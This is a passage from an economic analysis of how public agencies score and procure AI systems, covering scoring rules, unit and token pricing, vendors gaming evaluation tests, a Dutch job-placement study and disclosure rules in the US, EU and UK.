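| Best rule, √q + q/2 | 0.648 | 0.099 | 0.747 |

The best rule leaves the buyer about 6 per cent better off than scoring true value, although it reduces the total gain shared by the buyer and vendors. Choosing the lowest price among bids that meet a minimum quality does worst, even with the best possible minimum, 0.36. Every vendor supplies exactly the minimum, including vendors that could have supplied better quality cheaply. Asker and Cantillon (2008), in *Properties of scoring auctions*, prove in general that a buyer is better off scoring its true preferences than setting minimum standards and choosing on price. However, their proof does not count the cost of evaluating quality, and in this example scoring true value is only about 2 per cent better for the buyer than the best minimum. A buyer that finds evaluation expensive could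 reasonably prefer the minimum.

Adjusting the scoring rule matters less when more vendors compete. With five vendors instead of two, a buyer that scores true value gains 0.763 and one that uses the best rule gains 0.779, a difference of 2 per cent. The buyer gains several times as much from attracting three more vendors as from perfecting the rule.

To work out the best rule, the buyer also has to know the range of vendors' costs, which is hard in a market where those costs change within months. A cruder approach is to credit quality at a fixed fraction of its value. In the two-vendor example, the best fraction is 83 per cent, which secures about four-fifths of the possible improvement. But a buyer that credits less than about 66 per cent is worse off than if it had credited quality at its full value. The benefits agency's even split credits quality at $15,000 a point, which is about the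 best fraction for the example if the agency thinks a point is worth $18,000, but far too little if it thinks a point is worth $40,000.

### Sticking to the rule

Vendors will respond to a discounted credit for quality only if they believe that the buyer will stick to it. Under the best rule, a winner with θ = 1.25 supplies a quality of 0.44. After the bidding, raising the quality to 0.64 would be worth 0.27 to the buyer and would cost the vendor 0.24, so an amendment at any price in between would benefit them both. But vendors that expect such an amendment will bid as if the buyer scored true value, and the saving disappears. To keep the saving, the buyer has to be able to refuse the amendment even though it would benefit from it.

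Asker and Cantillon think that public buyers may find it fairly easy to commit to a scoring rule, because their procedures in effect bind them to the one they announced. A private firm could sign a contract with the vendors before the bidding and let an outsider audit the award, or rely on the reputation it builds over repeated purchases. AI contracts make the commitment harder to keep for either kind of buyer, because vendors release better models while a contract is running and the buyer has good reasons to amend the terms to get them.

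Officials who use the US best-value tradeoff cannot commit in this way, because the method has no formula. Its closest match in Asker and Cantillon's analysis is a "beauty contest", in which vendors know that the buyer cares about quality but not how much. A beauty contest serves the buyer as well as scoring true value does when bidding is open and moves in many small steps. It does worse in one of the sealed-bid formats they study, because a vendor who can bid only once may misjudge how much the buyer values quality and offer the wrong level.

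### Vendors that differ in several ways

AI vendors' costs usually differ in more than one way. One firm may install its system cheaply but find each further gain in accuracy expensive, while another has high set-up costs and a model that needs little improvement. Asker and Cantillon (2008) allow for any number of such differences. As long as price counts dollar for dollar and the vendors' costs are independent, a vendor's bidding depends only on the highest value of s(q) − c(q) that it can reach, which they call its pseudotype. Two vendors with different costs but the same pseudotype have the same chance of winning and earn the same expected profit.

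Vendors' costs are probably not independent when several vendors build on the same underlying model. If the model's developer raises its prices, all their costs rise, and each vendor can infer something about its rivals' costs from its own.

When vendors differ in more than one kind of cost, a simple scoring rule is no longer the best possible method. In *Procurement when price and quality matter* (2010), Asker and Cantillon let each vendor's fixed cost be high or low, and likewise its cost of extra quality. The best possible method then depends on fine details, including the number of vendors, and no ordinary-looking auction reproduces it. They therefore simulated many combinations of costs to see how much of the available improvement a good scoring rule secures. They measured that improvement as the difference between the buyer's gain under the best possible method and its gain from scoring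 true value.

The best scoring rule secured more than two-thirds of this difference on average, but only 13 per cent in the worst case. It did less well when vendors with low fixed costs tended to have high costs of quality, as with the two AI firms above. A crude rule that credited quality at 95 per cent of its value secured about 60 per cent of the difference when the discount changed the chances of winning, and otherwise was not clearly better than scoring true value. These percentages are shares of an improvement that may be small, as in the 6 per cent example. In the simulations, bargaining with vendors one at a time often left the buyer worse off than scoring true value.

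The best scoring rule changes again if vendors pay for quality before the award, whether or not they win. In *Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design*, Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev (2024) show that it may then reward quality either more or less steeply than Che's rule.

### When the contract cannot secure the quality

So far the winner has always delivered the quality it bid. Economists call such quality contractible, meaning that the two sides can write it into a contract, check it after delivery and enforce it. Suppose instead that the benefits agency scores the accuracy each vendor promises but cannot check it later. A vendor risks nothing by overpromising, so every vendor promises 99 per cent. The quality scores are then equal, and the lowest bidder wins.

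If good systems cost more to supply, choosing on price is then worse than choosing at random. In *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, Manelli and Vincent (1995) study a buyer whose vendors each have a fixed quality that only the vendor knows. In an earlier version of the paper, they observe that the lowest bidder typically supplies the lowest-quality object.

For example, suppose a system of quality q costs its vendor q and is worth 3q to the buyer, and q is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two vendors undercut each other until the one with the higher cost drops out. On average, the winner's quality is 1/3, which is worth 1 to the buyer, and the price is 2/3, so the buyer gains 1/3. If the buyer instead picks a vendor at random and offers it a price of 1, the vendor always accepts. The average quality is then 1/2, which is worth 1.5, so the buyer gains 1/2. Adding vendors makes the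 auction worse for the buyer, whereas in Che's model more competition always helped. With five vendors, the buyer gains only 1/6, because the cheapest of five systems is on average lower in quality than the cheapest of two.

Manelli and Vincent find that the best method is often to put the vendors in order and make each in turn a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Lopomo, Persico and Villa later proposed keeping the auction but setting a floor on the price. The price falls until it reaches the floor, and if several vendors are still willing to sell at that price, the buyer draws lots among them, according to Kellogg Insight's *How to Award Contracts When You’re Concerned about Quality* (2024). A higher floor costs the buyer more but makes the worst vendor less likely to win.

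The three economists tested the idea in a simulation, not a trial, using past Italian public contracts that had gone to the lowest bidder. They treated delays and cost overruns as signs of poor quality, and estimated that a floor would have raised contract prices but saved a few per cent overall once they counted the overruns and delays. Estache, Foucart and Serebrisky (2025), in *Can Lotteries Improve Procurement Outcomes?*, argue for adding lotteries to public buyers' methods, and they too describe the evidence as modest.

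A price floor is the best solution only when the lowest bids are the problem. In *Optimal Procurement Design*, Zhang (2026) shows that in other cases the buyer should bar one or more ranges of prices, possibly in the middle of the scale. A vendor that would have bid inside a barred range moves up to the next permitted price, and the buyer draws lots if several vendors tie there. Zhang gives the stability of custom software as an example of quality that stays uncertain until long after the contract.

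All these remedies are based on the idea that a cheap system is probably a poor one, which is doubtful for AI. A vendor may bid low because its model needs less computing power to produce the same answer, or because it is willing to lose money to win customers. A price floor would make the agency pay an efficient vendor more than it would have bid, and give up the discount from a vendor willing to take a loss, without any gain in quality.

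Agencies probably have more to gain from making more qualities of an AI system enforceable by contract. Response time, hours of availability, where the data are stored and which version of the model is running are easy to put in a contract because logs record them. A contract can also cover accuracy on the agency's own letters if it states how the agency will sample the letters, who will grade them and what the vendor owes if accuracy falls short.

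To enforce such a term, the agency has to check many outputs. Suppose a vendor has promised 90 per cent accuracy and delivers 87. The agency would have to grade about 670 letters to have an 80 per cent chance of catching the shortfall, with no more than a 5 per cent chance of accusing a vendor that kept its promise. Rare errors require much larger samples. If the system invents a disability in one summary out of 10,000, the agency would need to check about 30,000 summaries to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case. Other qualities are hard to cover in any contract term, such as how well the system will handle letters about a benefit that doesn't exist yet, or whether it will withstand an attack nobody has devised.

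Che's argument for weighting quality at close to its value therefore applies to response time and measured accuracy, but not to a written assurance that the system is robust. Such an assurance deserves few points however much the agency cares about robustness, because the points would go to whichever vendor writes the best one. Edwards criticizes this mistake, complaining that evaluators score information the vendor doesn't promise to make good on. If robustness matters, the agency can set a pass mark based on its own tests or make part of the payment depend on results.

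### Unit prices and the final bill

A bid's price can mislead the buyer, even though price seems like the one criterion that every contract can secure. Many vendors bid a price per unit, and the buyer scores the total by multiplying each unit price by its own forecast of the quantity. A vendor that forecasts the quantities better than the buyer can make its bid look cheaper than it is.

When the US Forest Service sold timber, it estimated how much of each species stood on a tract, logging firms bid a price per unit for each species, and the highest estimated total won. The winner then paid for what it actually cut. *Information and Competition in U.S. Forest Service Timber Auctions* (Athey and Levin, 2001) gives the example of a tract that the Service believes is half Douglas fir and half hemlock, while a firm's own survey finds 60 per cent fir. The firm could bid $100 for each species, or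 $50 for fir and $150 for hemlock. Both bids average $100 per unit on the Service's estimates. But the firm expects to pay an average of only $90 under the second bid, because it has put the higher price on hemlock, which it believes the Service overestimated.

Athey and Levin compared bids with the timber later cut in 697 open auctions in Oregon and Washington between 1976 and 1990. In 58 per cent of the sales, the winning bid was unbalanced in the profitable direction. Winning firms paid on average about $3.50 less per thousand board feet than they had bid; the average bid was $125. In 17 per cent of the sales, a losing bid would have brought the Service more money at the quantities actually cut.

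The Service lost less than these figures suggest, because firms competed for the chance to profit from its errors. When the Service's estimate of a species' share was off by another 5 percentage points, the gap between bid and payment grew by about $4, but winning bids rose by about $3.20. The remaining loss was too small to distinguish from zero.

Buyers of construction work face the same problem in reverse, since they pay the winner. Bolotnyy and Vasserman (2019), in *Scaling Auctions as Insurance*, describe a job for which the state forecasts 10 tons of concrete and 20 packs of traffic cones, while the contractors expect to use 12 tons and 16 packs. One contractor has costs of $12 a ton and $18 a pack and wants to bid a total of $500. If it bid $14 a ton and $18 a pack, it would expect to collect $456. Given its dislike of risk, its best bid is $47.78 a ton and $1.12 a pack. That bid has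 the same total on the state's forecast, but the contractor would expect to collect about $591.

Massachusetts contractors bid this way on 440 bridge projects, but they held back somewhat. If they had cared only about expected profit, they would have bid almost nothing on every item except the one most likely to overrun. *The case for scaling auctions when spending on infrastructure*, a summary of the published study written by its two authors for Microeconomic Insights, reports that they also bid lower on items whose quantities were hard to predict, which suggests that they wanted to limit their risk. Vasserman told Murray (2023), who reported on the study for Stanford's business school, that contractors behave like asset managers who hedge their bets. The state reserved the right to reject heavily skewed bids but never managed to enforce it, and a 2017 proposal for minimum unit prices failed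 after contractors protested.

Changing the weights is not a simple fix. *Optimal Scaling Auctions* (Hernández-Chanto and Rivera Mora, 2024) shows that when a buyer raises its forecast quantity for one item, a risk-averse vendor shifts its high unit prices to other items, because a high price on that item now adds more to the vendor's total.

Bolotnyy and Vasserman estimate that paying a single lump sum for each job would have raised Massachusetts's spending by 42 per cent in the median auction, because contractors would have charged for bearing the risk of overruns. They estimate that even perfect forecasts of quantities would have raised spending by almost 2 per cent, because contractors would no longer have made the mistakes that had been saving the state money.

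### Paying for AI by the token

AI vendors often charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. They commonly charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, so they can submit the same kind of unbalanced bid. Suppose the benefits agency forecasts 900 million input tokens and 100 million output tokens each year. A vendor could charge $2 per million for input and $10 for output, or $1 and $19, and either bid comes to $2,800 on the agency's forecast. If the vendor knows that its model writes long chains of reasoning and that the true output will be 200 million tokens, it expects to collect $3,800 from the first bid and $4,700 from the second. The timber and bridge studies, which could compare bids with the quantities later cut or used, show what vendors do when they have the chance. They don't show what AI vendors have done, so the argument for AI rests on analogy.

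The analogy also understates the problem, because the trees on a tract are the same whoever wins the sale, but the number of tokens a task takes depends on the vendor's model. Suppose one vendor charges $3 per million tokens and its model uses 40,000 tokens on a task, while another charges $5 and uses 15,000. The first vendor's price per token is 40 per cent lower, but a task costs $0.12 with the first and $0.075 with the second. A buyer that scores the price per token will choose the system that costs 60 per cent more to use, even if neither vendor misleads anyone.

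The agency can avoid the error by running each system on the same sample of letters and scoring the whole bill, or by asking for a fixed price per summary. The bridge results are weaker evidence against a fixed price here, because most of the bridge contractors were small family firms with good reason to fear a loss on one job, and a state official on site had to approve every change in quantities. A large AI vendor can spread its risk over many customers, and its own engineers decide how many tokens the model uses. Bolotnyy and Vasserman report that Boston's transit authority moved to lump sums in the mid-2000s, in large part because subway work was harder to specify in advance and left contractors more say over the quantities. AI services look more like the subway work. But a vendor on a fixed price per summary earns more by using less computing power, so the agency must also be able to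 enforce a standard of accuracy.

### Offers of a dollar

In 2025 some AI vendors offered their products to US agencies for almost nothing through OneGov, a programme in which GSA negotiates prices for the whole federal government. OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year, Anthropic offered Claude for $1, and Google offered a package of Gemini tools for $0.47 per agency. These deals show that leading AI vendors will charge far less than their costs to gain a foothold, and that a very low price does not necessarily mean a poor product. They are not evidence that any vendor gamed a price formula, because GSA negotiated the deals and did not score the offers against each other.

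In a scored contest, such an offer could outweigh every other criterion. Suppose one vendor charges $1 for the first year and $900,000 for each of the next two, while another charges $500,000 in all three. The second is cheaper over the three years, at $1.5m against $1.8m. But if the benefits agency scored only the first year's price, its relative formula would give the first vendor 100 points and the second 0.0002. By the time the renewal price took effect, the agency's staff would know the first vendor's tool and the agency's other software would depend on it, so the vendor could charge up to roughly what it would cost the agency to switch. The agency can protect itself by requiring a binding price for every year it expects to use the system and scoring the total.

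## Why contests draw effort toward the test

In Che's auction model, a vendor pays for quality only after it has won. AI vendors do much of their work before the award, when they train the model, adapt it to the buyer's documents and prepare the demonstration. They have to decide how much of that work should go into improving the product and how much into raising the score. Two theories from labour economics help explain the choice, one about jobs in which the employer can measure only part of the work and the other about pay that depends on rank.

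### Rewarding the part that can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied employees who divide their attention between several tasks. Suppose there are two, and the employer pays a bonus for each unit of output on the first but cannot measure the second. In the simplest case, apart from the bonus, the employee cares only about the total amount of attention the work takes, not how it is divided. Because only attention to the first task earns a bonus, even a small bonus draws all of the employee's attention to that task.

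If the employer needs both tasks done, the best bonus can be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a moderate amount of work for a fixed wage, and without a bonus, workers have no reason to neglect the second task. This could explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well. The two economists apply the argument to teachers' pay. Critics of tying it to pupils' test results feared that teachers would neglect creative thinking and clear writing to teach the narrow skills on the test.

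The argument depends on the two tasks competing for the same attention. If extra work on the first did not make the second harder, a bonus for the first would not change the effort put into the second.

UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits, had a version of this problem when it hired private firms to find people work. Some contracts tied half of the firm's fee to placements and others tied all of it, and a placement counted if the employment contract ran for at least six months. Koning (2012) reports in his inaugural lecture, *Leren Re-integreren*, that firms paid entirely by results placed about 3 percentage points more of the unemployed than firms paid half by results. The whole gain was in jobs with contracts of twelve months or less. A short job can lead to a lasting one, as he points out, but the fee did not reward firms for making sure it did.

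A buyer running a competition can't remove the reward for a high score the way an employer can set a bonus to zero. Somebody has to win the contract, and unless the buyer draws lots, a higher score will improve a vendor's chances. If the buyer gives a test less weight, vendors shift some of their preparation to other criteria.

### What one more point is worth

How strongly a competition rewards the score is the subject of the second theory. In the model of Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, two workers compete for a prize. Each one's output is the sum of effort and luck, and the higher output wins. A worker keeps adding effort until the cost of a little more equals

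W × h,

where W is the difference between the winner's pay and the loser's, and h is how much one more unit of output raises the chance of winning. For a vendor, W is the profit it would make on the contract.

Suppose two vendors compete for a contract that would bring the winner a profit of $1m. Each system's test score has a standard error of 3 points, about what the benefits agency would get from grading 100 letters if the system handles 90 per cent of them correctly. The difference between the two scores then has a standard error of about 4.2 points. If the vendors are equally good, one more point raises a vendor's chance of winning by about 9.4 percentage points, so it is worth about $94,000. If one vendor is 10 points ahead, another point changes either vendor's chance by only about 0.6 percentage points. It is then worth less than $6,000, so gaming the test is worth paying for only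 when the contest is close.

A buyer that tries to improve the contest can make gaming more attractive. Lazear and Rosen show that when abilities are known in advance, a suitable handicap lets strong and weak workers compete efficiently. But a handicap brings the contestants closer together, which raises the value of every point, whether gamed or real. A more precise test has a similar effect. Grading 400 letters instead of 100 halves the error and makes the agency more likely to pick the better system, but it also doubles the value of a point between evenly matched vendors, to $188,000.

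Lazear and Rosen also prove that when workers are indifferent to risk, an employer can choose prizes that produce the same effort as paying for each unit of output. A competition in which one more point is worth $94,000 to a vendor is much like a bonus of $94,000 a point. It will therefore draw effort away from whatever the buyer does not score, for the reason Holmstrom and Milgrom gave.

### Real work and gaming in one model

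A simple model combines the two theories. Before the competition a vendor can raise its score by r points through real improvement and by g points through gaming:

score = starting quality + r + g + measurement error.

In the terms used earlier, ΔS is r + g, ΔP is r, and g is the gamed part. Let the cost be

$100,000 × (r²/2 + kg²/2).

The first point earned through real improvement costs $50,000, and each further point costs more because the easy improvements come first. The ratio k is the cost of gaming any number of points divided by the cost of earning them through real work. If k is 0.5, gaming costs half as much.

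The competition pays the same for either kind of point, so the vendor pursues each kind until the cost of a little more equals the value of a point. Calling that value b, and measuring it in units of $100,000, this gives r = b and g = b/k. The share of the gain that comes from gaming is

g/(r + g) = 1/(1 + k).

The share is two thirds when k = 0.5, half when k = 1, and a fifth when k = 4.

The share of the gain that comes from gaming does not depend on the value of a point. In the contest for a $1m profit, b is 0.94, so each vendor gains 0.94 points from real work and 1.88 from gaming, at a cost of about $44,000 and $88,000 respectively. If the profit were $500,000, both gains would halve, but gaming would still make up two thirds of the total. In this model a buyer can reduce the gamed share only by making gaming more expensive relative to real improvement, not by offering a smaller contract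 or running a looser contest.

The gamed share stays constant as the prize grows only if the costs of gaming and real improvement rise in the same way. If a vendor soon runs out of easy tricks, a larger prize mostly leads to more real improvement, and the gamed share falls. If real improvement soon requires training a new model while practice material for the test remains easy to buy, the gamed share rises with the prize.

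So far, gaming does not displace any real work, so the conclusion is fairly mild. A vendor would add the same 0.94 points of quality if gaming were impossible. The problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, where gaming displaces real work, appears only when both kinds of effort come out of the same budget.

Suppose the vendor has a fixed team of engineers until the deadline, so its total effort, r²/2 + kg²/2, cannot exceed 150, where r is the points gained by improving the product and g is the points gained by gaming. If gaming were impossible, the team would put all its effort into the product and improve it by 17.3 points. With k = 0.5, the team gets the highest score by improving the product by 10 points and gaming another 20. The buyer sees the score rise by 30 points instead of 17.3, but gets a worse system than if gaming were impossible.

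If a vendor's budget is fixed, a larger prize can also make its product worse. Most vendors have other customers, who will pay for real improvement but not for points on this buyer's test. As the prize grows relative to what those customers will pay, the vendor spends more of its budget on gaming the test and less on improving the product.

| Value of a point in the competition (own calculation, k = 0.5) | Real improvement | Gaming | Rise in score |
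|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.3 | 0 | 17.3 |
| Same as a real point to other customers | 14.1 | 14.1 | 28.3 |
| Four times as much | 11.5 | 18.4 | 29.8 |
| Vendor has no other customers | 10.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 |

Actual vendors are somewhere between the two versions. Given a year, a large firm can hire more people and rent more computing power, so gaming the test need not take much effort away from the product. With only six weeks, it can't add to the few engineers who know the system well, and any time they spend on gaming is lost to the product. Short deadlines may therefore harm the product more than large prizes do.

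Other customers protect the buyer only if they judge the product by using it. If they choose by the same public benchmark, gaming it helps the vendor win them too, and the protection weakens. A test that the benefits agency writes for its own competition does not have this problem, since gaming it does not help the vendor win other customers.

### When the losers have paid too

Economists call a competition a research contest when vendors invest before the award and the losers get nothing back. South Korea's national AI contest resembles one because the teams build their models before each round and the team that comes last gets no chips for the next.

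More vendors always helped the buyer in Che's model, but in a research contest each new vendor also discourages the others. With the same $1m profit and the same error of 3 points, one more point raises the chance of winning by 9.4 percentage points with two equal vendors, 7.8 with five and 5.1 with ten. Each vendor therefore invests less as the field grows. With k = 0.5, the vendors together spend about $265,000 if there are two, $450,000 if there are five and $395,000 if there are ten. With five or ten, most of that money goes into systems the buyer won't use.

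Several economists have concluded that the buyer should limit the number of contestants. In *Digging for Golden Carrots*, Taylor (1995) models firms that pay for repeated chances at an invention and compete for a fixed prize, which goes to the best one. He finds that the buyer gains by limiting entry. Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, argue that two contestants are often enough and that the buyer can find the right two by auctioning the places. In *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, by Che and Gale (2003), the buyer also invites two suppliers but lets them name the prize they want for the finished product. If one supplier is more efficient, the buyer should handicap it.

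Andreyanov and colleagues reach a different answer when quality is contractible and vendors know their own costs. In their symmetric scoring auction, each dollar a vendor must spend before the award counts as a dollar divided by the vendor's chance of winning. A vendor with median costs wins half the time against one rival but only one time in 16 against four, so with four rivals, a dollar of advance spending on quality must be justified as if it were $16. The best level of quality therefore falls as more vendors compete. Yet they find, under a fairly weak assumption, that a buyer choosing only how many vendors to admit should admit either all of them or just one. Admitting one avoids duplicated spending, while admitting all gives the best chance of finding a low-cost vendor.

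The number differs between these models partly because they make different assumptions about what the buyer can observe and enforce. None of them includes gaming, because they assume effort only improves quality. Adding gaming strengthens the case for a small field. In the example with k = 0.5, five equal vendors each spend about $60,000 on gaming, or $300,000 in total, for a contract that will earn one of them $1m.

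### Wasted effort and wrong winners

If all vendors are equally good at gaming, the weighted ranking stays the same and the buyer still chooses the right system, though it will overestimate how good every system is. The $300,000 is wasted, and vendors will try to recover it in their prices.

A worse product is more likely to win if its vendor is better at gaming the test. Suppose Hazel's system is two points better than Juniper's, and they compete for the $1m profit under the same conditions as before. If neither games, Hazel wins 68 per cent of the time, and Juniper wins the rest because of random measurement errors. The odds are the same if both game with k = 0.5. If only Juniper games, Hazel wins 51 per cent of the time.

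The buyer loses little from this. It gets the worse system 17 percentage points more often, but that system is only two points worse, so the average loss is about a third of a point. Gaming on this scale does little harm because it can overturn only small leads. The danger grows as gaming gets easier. If k were 0.2 for Juniper, it would gain almost five points by gaming and have an even chance of winning with a product nearly five points worse than Hazel's.

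It would help the buyer to know whether vendors differ much in k, which depends partly on whether they can buy help. In the Korean contest, the data seller AfterQuery reportedly offered its services to more than one team. If every vendor can buy the same practice material at the same price, the ranking is distorted less, although the waste may be greater. A firm that knows a test unusually well, perhaps because it helped write it, has an advantage that its rivals cannot buy.

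### Why the winner's score is usually too high

Even if no vendor games the test, the winning score tends to overstate the winner's quality, because the buyer picks the highest score and that score is likely to contain an error in the vendor's favor. Suppose five vendors offer equally good systems and the test measures each with an independent error whose standard deviation is 3 points. The highest of five such errors averages 1.16 standard deviations above zero, so the top score exceeds the winner's true quality by about 3.5 points on average. The excess is about 1.7 points with two vendors and about 4.6 with ten.

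A benefits agency that tested five vendors on 100 letters each should not be surprised if the winner scores three or four points lower on the next batch. Only a larger drop would give the agency much reason to suspect gaming.

The overstatement is smaller when the vendors differ in true quality, because more of the winner's lead then comes from quality. If the true quality of the five systems has a standard deviation of 3 points, the same as the error, the winner's score is too high by about 2.5 points on average. The agency's best estimate is then that half of any vendor's distance from the average is luck. A winner that scored 88 when the average was 80 would probably have scored about 84 without the error.

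Giving every vendor the same letters also helps. Some batches are harder than others, but an error that affects all the scores equally cannot change the ranking or add to the winner's relative luck. When price counts as well as quality, the buyer selects less strongly on the test result, which reduces the overstatement further.

A larger test reduces the error. With 400 letters per vendor, the excess for five equal systems falls from 3.5 points to about 1.7. But as the error falls, each point becomes worth more to the vendors, and they spend more to gain it. The agency can avoid this trade-off if it only wants to know how good the winner is. It can choose the winner on one batch of letters and then grade that system on a second batch, which gives a score free of the overstatement.

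### What happened when a Dutch agency changed its weights

Few studies connect the weights in a competition to the work that the buyer later received. One of the best is *The impact of scoring weights on price and quality outcomes* (Koning and Van de Meerendonk, 2014), which examines UWV's purchases of job-placement services. It relies on the agency having changed the weights while it kept buying services for much the same groups of people. Koning and Van de Meerendonk also describe the method and results, with a UWV adviser, in a Dutch article, *De prijs van kwaliteit bij aanbesteding* (Koning, Kamp and Van de Meerendonk, 2013).

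The data cover 6,018 bids by 218 firms between 2003 and 2007, for 1,433 groups of clients. UWV scored bids on four criteria: price, the share of clients the firm expected to place in work, the firm's past results with similar clients (its reputation), and a written description of its method. New firms had no past results, so UWV scored them on the other three criteria. For established firms, the average weights changed as follows:

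| Criterion | 2003 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 18.6% | 28.5% | 23.7% |
| Promised placements | 24.5% | 11.0% | 12.6% |
| Reputation | 31.3% | 33.8% | 27.9% |
| Written method | 25.6% | 26.6% | 35.8% |

When the weight on method rose for one group of clients but not for another, the researchers checked whether placements rose more in the first group. Simply comparing tenders with different weights would mislead, because UWV may have weighted price more heavily for people who were easy to place. The researchers also knew how many people each winning firm had placed, an average of 37 per cent of its clients.

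The table below gives their estimates of the effect of moving ten percentage points of weight from price to another criterion. The last column compares each established firm with itself across tenders, so it excludes any effect of different firms winning.

| Criterion that gains weight | Contract price | Share placed, all firms | Share placed, established firms | Same established firm compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
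| Promised placements | +8% | no clear effect | no clear effect | +2.6 points |
| Reputation | +8% | +1.2 points | +3.3 points | +4.0 points |
| Written method | +16% | +3.1 points | +4.6 points | +3.6 points |

Giving more weight to promised placements raised prices and did not, overall, put more people into work. UWV did not hold firms to their promises, which Koning called "cheap talk" in his lecture. The theory predicts that such a criterion will fail, since a vendor can raise a promise at almost no cost (k is close to zero in the model).

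One estimate does not fit, because the same established firm placed more people when promises counted for more. Firms with a record knew that UWV would score their results in a later tender, so perhaps those that had promised more also tried harder. That is only a guess, and the 2013 article concludes that the criterion was not very effective.

The study also does not show that firms inflated their promises, because the published results do not compare each firm's promise with what it delivered. It does not show that inflated promises changed who won, either. The gains from reputation and method remained when the researchers compared each firm with itself, so the gains came mainly from firms behaving differently rather than from UWV choosing better firms. The researchers found this odd, since the purpose of a tender is to select. They suggest that either UWV was already choosing the best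 firms or the tender failed to select them.

The result for reputation fits the multitask theory. Scoring past results gives a firm a reason to care about the job after winning it, because today's placements earn points in the next tender. The evidence is somewhat less secure than the table suggests, because the early estimates in Koning's lecture showed a gain only for written method and none for experience with the client group.

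The success of the written method is more surprising, because Edwards's objection to essay-writing competitions implies that UWV's evaluators would have rewarded good writers. But giving the essay more weight was associated with more people in work. Koning (2019), in *Vijf vragen en antwoorden over aanbesteding en contractering van re-integratie*, suggests that preparing the description may itself improve the work. For example, a firm that has to explain why its approach suits people with back injuries may develop a more suitable approach. According to the 2013 article, firms may also have assigned better advisers.

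It is less clear whether the extra quality was worth its price. The 2013 article estimates that more weight on method pays for itself if a placement saves at least €20,000 in benefits, while more weight on reputation needs savings of only about €9,000. The average benefit cost about €19,000 a year, so more weight on reputation was clearly worth the money and more weight on method roughly broke even. Koning wrote in 2019 that less weight on price had raised bids but not the prices of the winners, which would strengthen the case for quality. The 2013 estimates contradict him: contract prices rose with more weight on any of the three quality criteria.

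The findings apply only partly to AI. UWV bought the work of advisers, who could try harder after the award, whereas an AI vendor has done much of its work by then. The Dutch firms also bid for similar contracts every year or two, so a good record soon helped them. An AI vendor may never bid to the same agency again, and if it does, it will probably offer a different model from the one its record is based on. Many AI vendors are also new to the agencies they sell to, and for new firms the researchers found no clear effect of any criterion on placements, though they had only 215 observations.

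The result for written method probably applies least well today. Between 2003 and 2007, a firm needed skilled people to produce a convincing plan. A language model can now draft one in minutes, and a vendor that can describe the job without thinking it through may earn the points without the improvement that used to come with them.

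## Whether the criteria and the tests should be published

A buyer can disclose four things about its scoring. The benefits agency could tell vendors its criteria, such as accuracy and price. It could add the weights, such as 50 per cent each. It could explain its grading method, such as how many points a summary loses for an invented fact and which formula converts price into points. It could also release the test items, which are the letters each system must summarise.

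All four help vendors prepare, but in different ways. A vendor that learns that accuracy carries half the points has a reason to build a more accurate system, but if it also learns which 200 letters the agency will use, it can write 200 good summaries in advance without improving the system.

### What public buyers have to disclose

A private firm can choose how much to disclose. Public buyers generally have to publish the criteria and some indication of the weights, but have more freedom over the rest.

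| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Required | Required | Required |
| Weights | Relative importance, in words or numbers | A weight or range for each criterion; a ranking if weighting is impossible | Percentages, a ranking or another description |
| Grading method | Not required | Not required, but it may not alter the published weights | The buyer must describe how it will assess bids |
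| Test items | No express duty | No express duty | No express duty |

In the US, two statutes, one for defence agencies and one for civilian agencies, require an agency to state in its invitation every significant criterion and its relative importance. The agency must also say whether the criteria other than price, taken together, matter significantly more than price, about as much, or significantly less. It may award the contract only on the criteria it has stated.

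The rewrite of the acquisition rules since 2025 has left these duties in place. GSA's *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15* (2025) lists the statutes on evaluation criteria among those that the new text retains. GSA's staff have followed that text since November 2025, and the Pentagon's since March 2026 under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* (2026). The government proposed a permanent version in September 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. According to Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, another proposal would make acquisition rules lapse after four years unless a statute requires them or the government renews them. The duty to publish criteria is statutory, so it would not lapse.

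American vendors may still learn little about the weights. The Army's supplement to the rules, AFARS *Subpart 5115.3*, forbids stating relative importance in points or percentages. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may use numerical weights but must publish them if it does, under NRCAR *Subpart 2015.3*. The pre-rewrite version of Federal Acquisition Regulation *15.304 Evaluation factors and significant subfactors* lets agencies withhold their grading method. But under one procedure added by the rewrite, an agency that narrows the field in phases must tell vendors what they need to do to reach the next phase, as Panichelli (2026) notes in *Decoding a Revolution*.

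Article 67 of the EU's Directive 2014/24 is stricter about weights. A buyer must publish the weight of each criterion, though it may give a range with a reasonable maximum spread. It may list the criteria in order of importance only if there are objective reasons why it cannot weight them.

The UK's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, gives buyers more freedom over weights but requires them to disclose more about grading. They can indicate the criteria's relative importance with percentages, a ranking or another method, and must describe how they will assess bids against the criteria. A description of the marking scale and the kind of test would probably be enough, since the Act does not require buyers to publish the test questions.

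### The Flemish housing survey

The leading European decision on grading methods is the European Court of Justice's *TNS Dimarso* (2016). In 2012 the Flemish Region invited bids for a housing survey, with 50 points for quality and 50 for price. Its evaluators graded each bid's quality "high", "satisfactory" or "low", a scale the invitation had not mentioned. Three of the four bids were graded "high". The fourth had the lowest price but was graded "low" and came last. The region chose the cheapest of the three "high" bids, at €913,570 for the basic survey. Dimarso, also graded "high", had bid €987,360, and it sued.

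The Court held that the region did not have to publish its grading method in advance, because evaluators need some leeway in organising their work. But the method may not alter the criteria or their published weights, and the buyer should normally settle it before opening the bids, to avoid favouritism. The Court suspected that the Flemish scale had altered the weights, because three bids with the same grade could be separated only by price, however much their quality differed. It left the Belgian court to decide whether this had happened.

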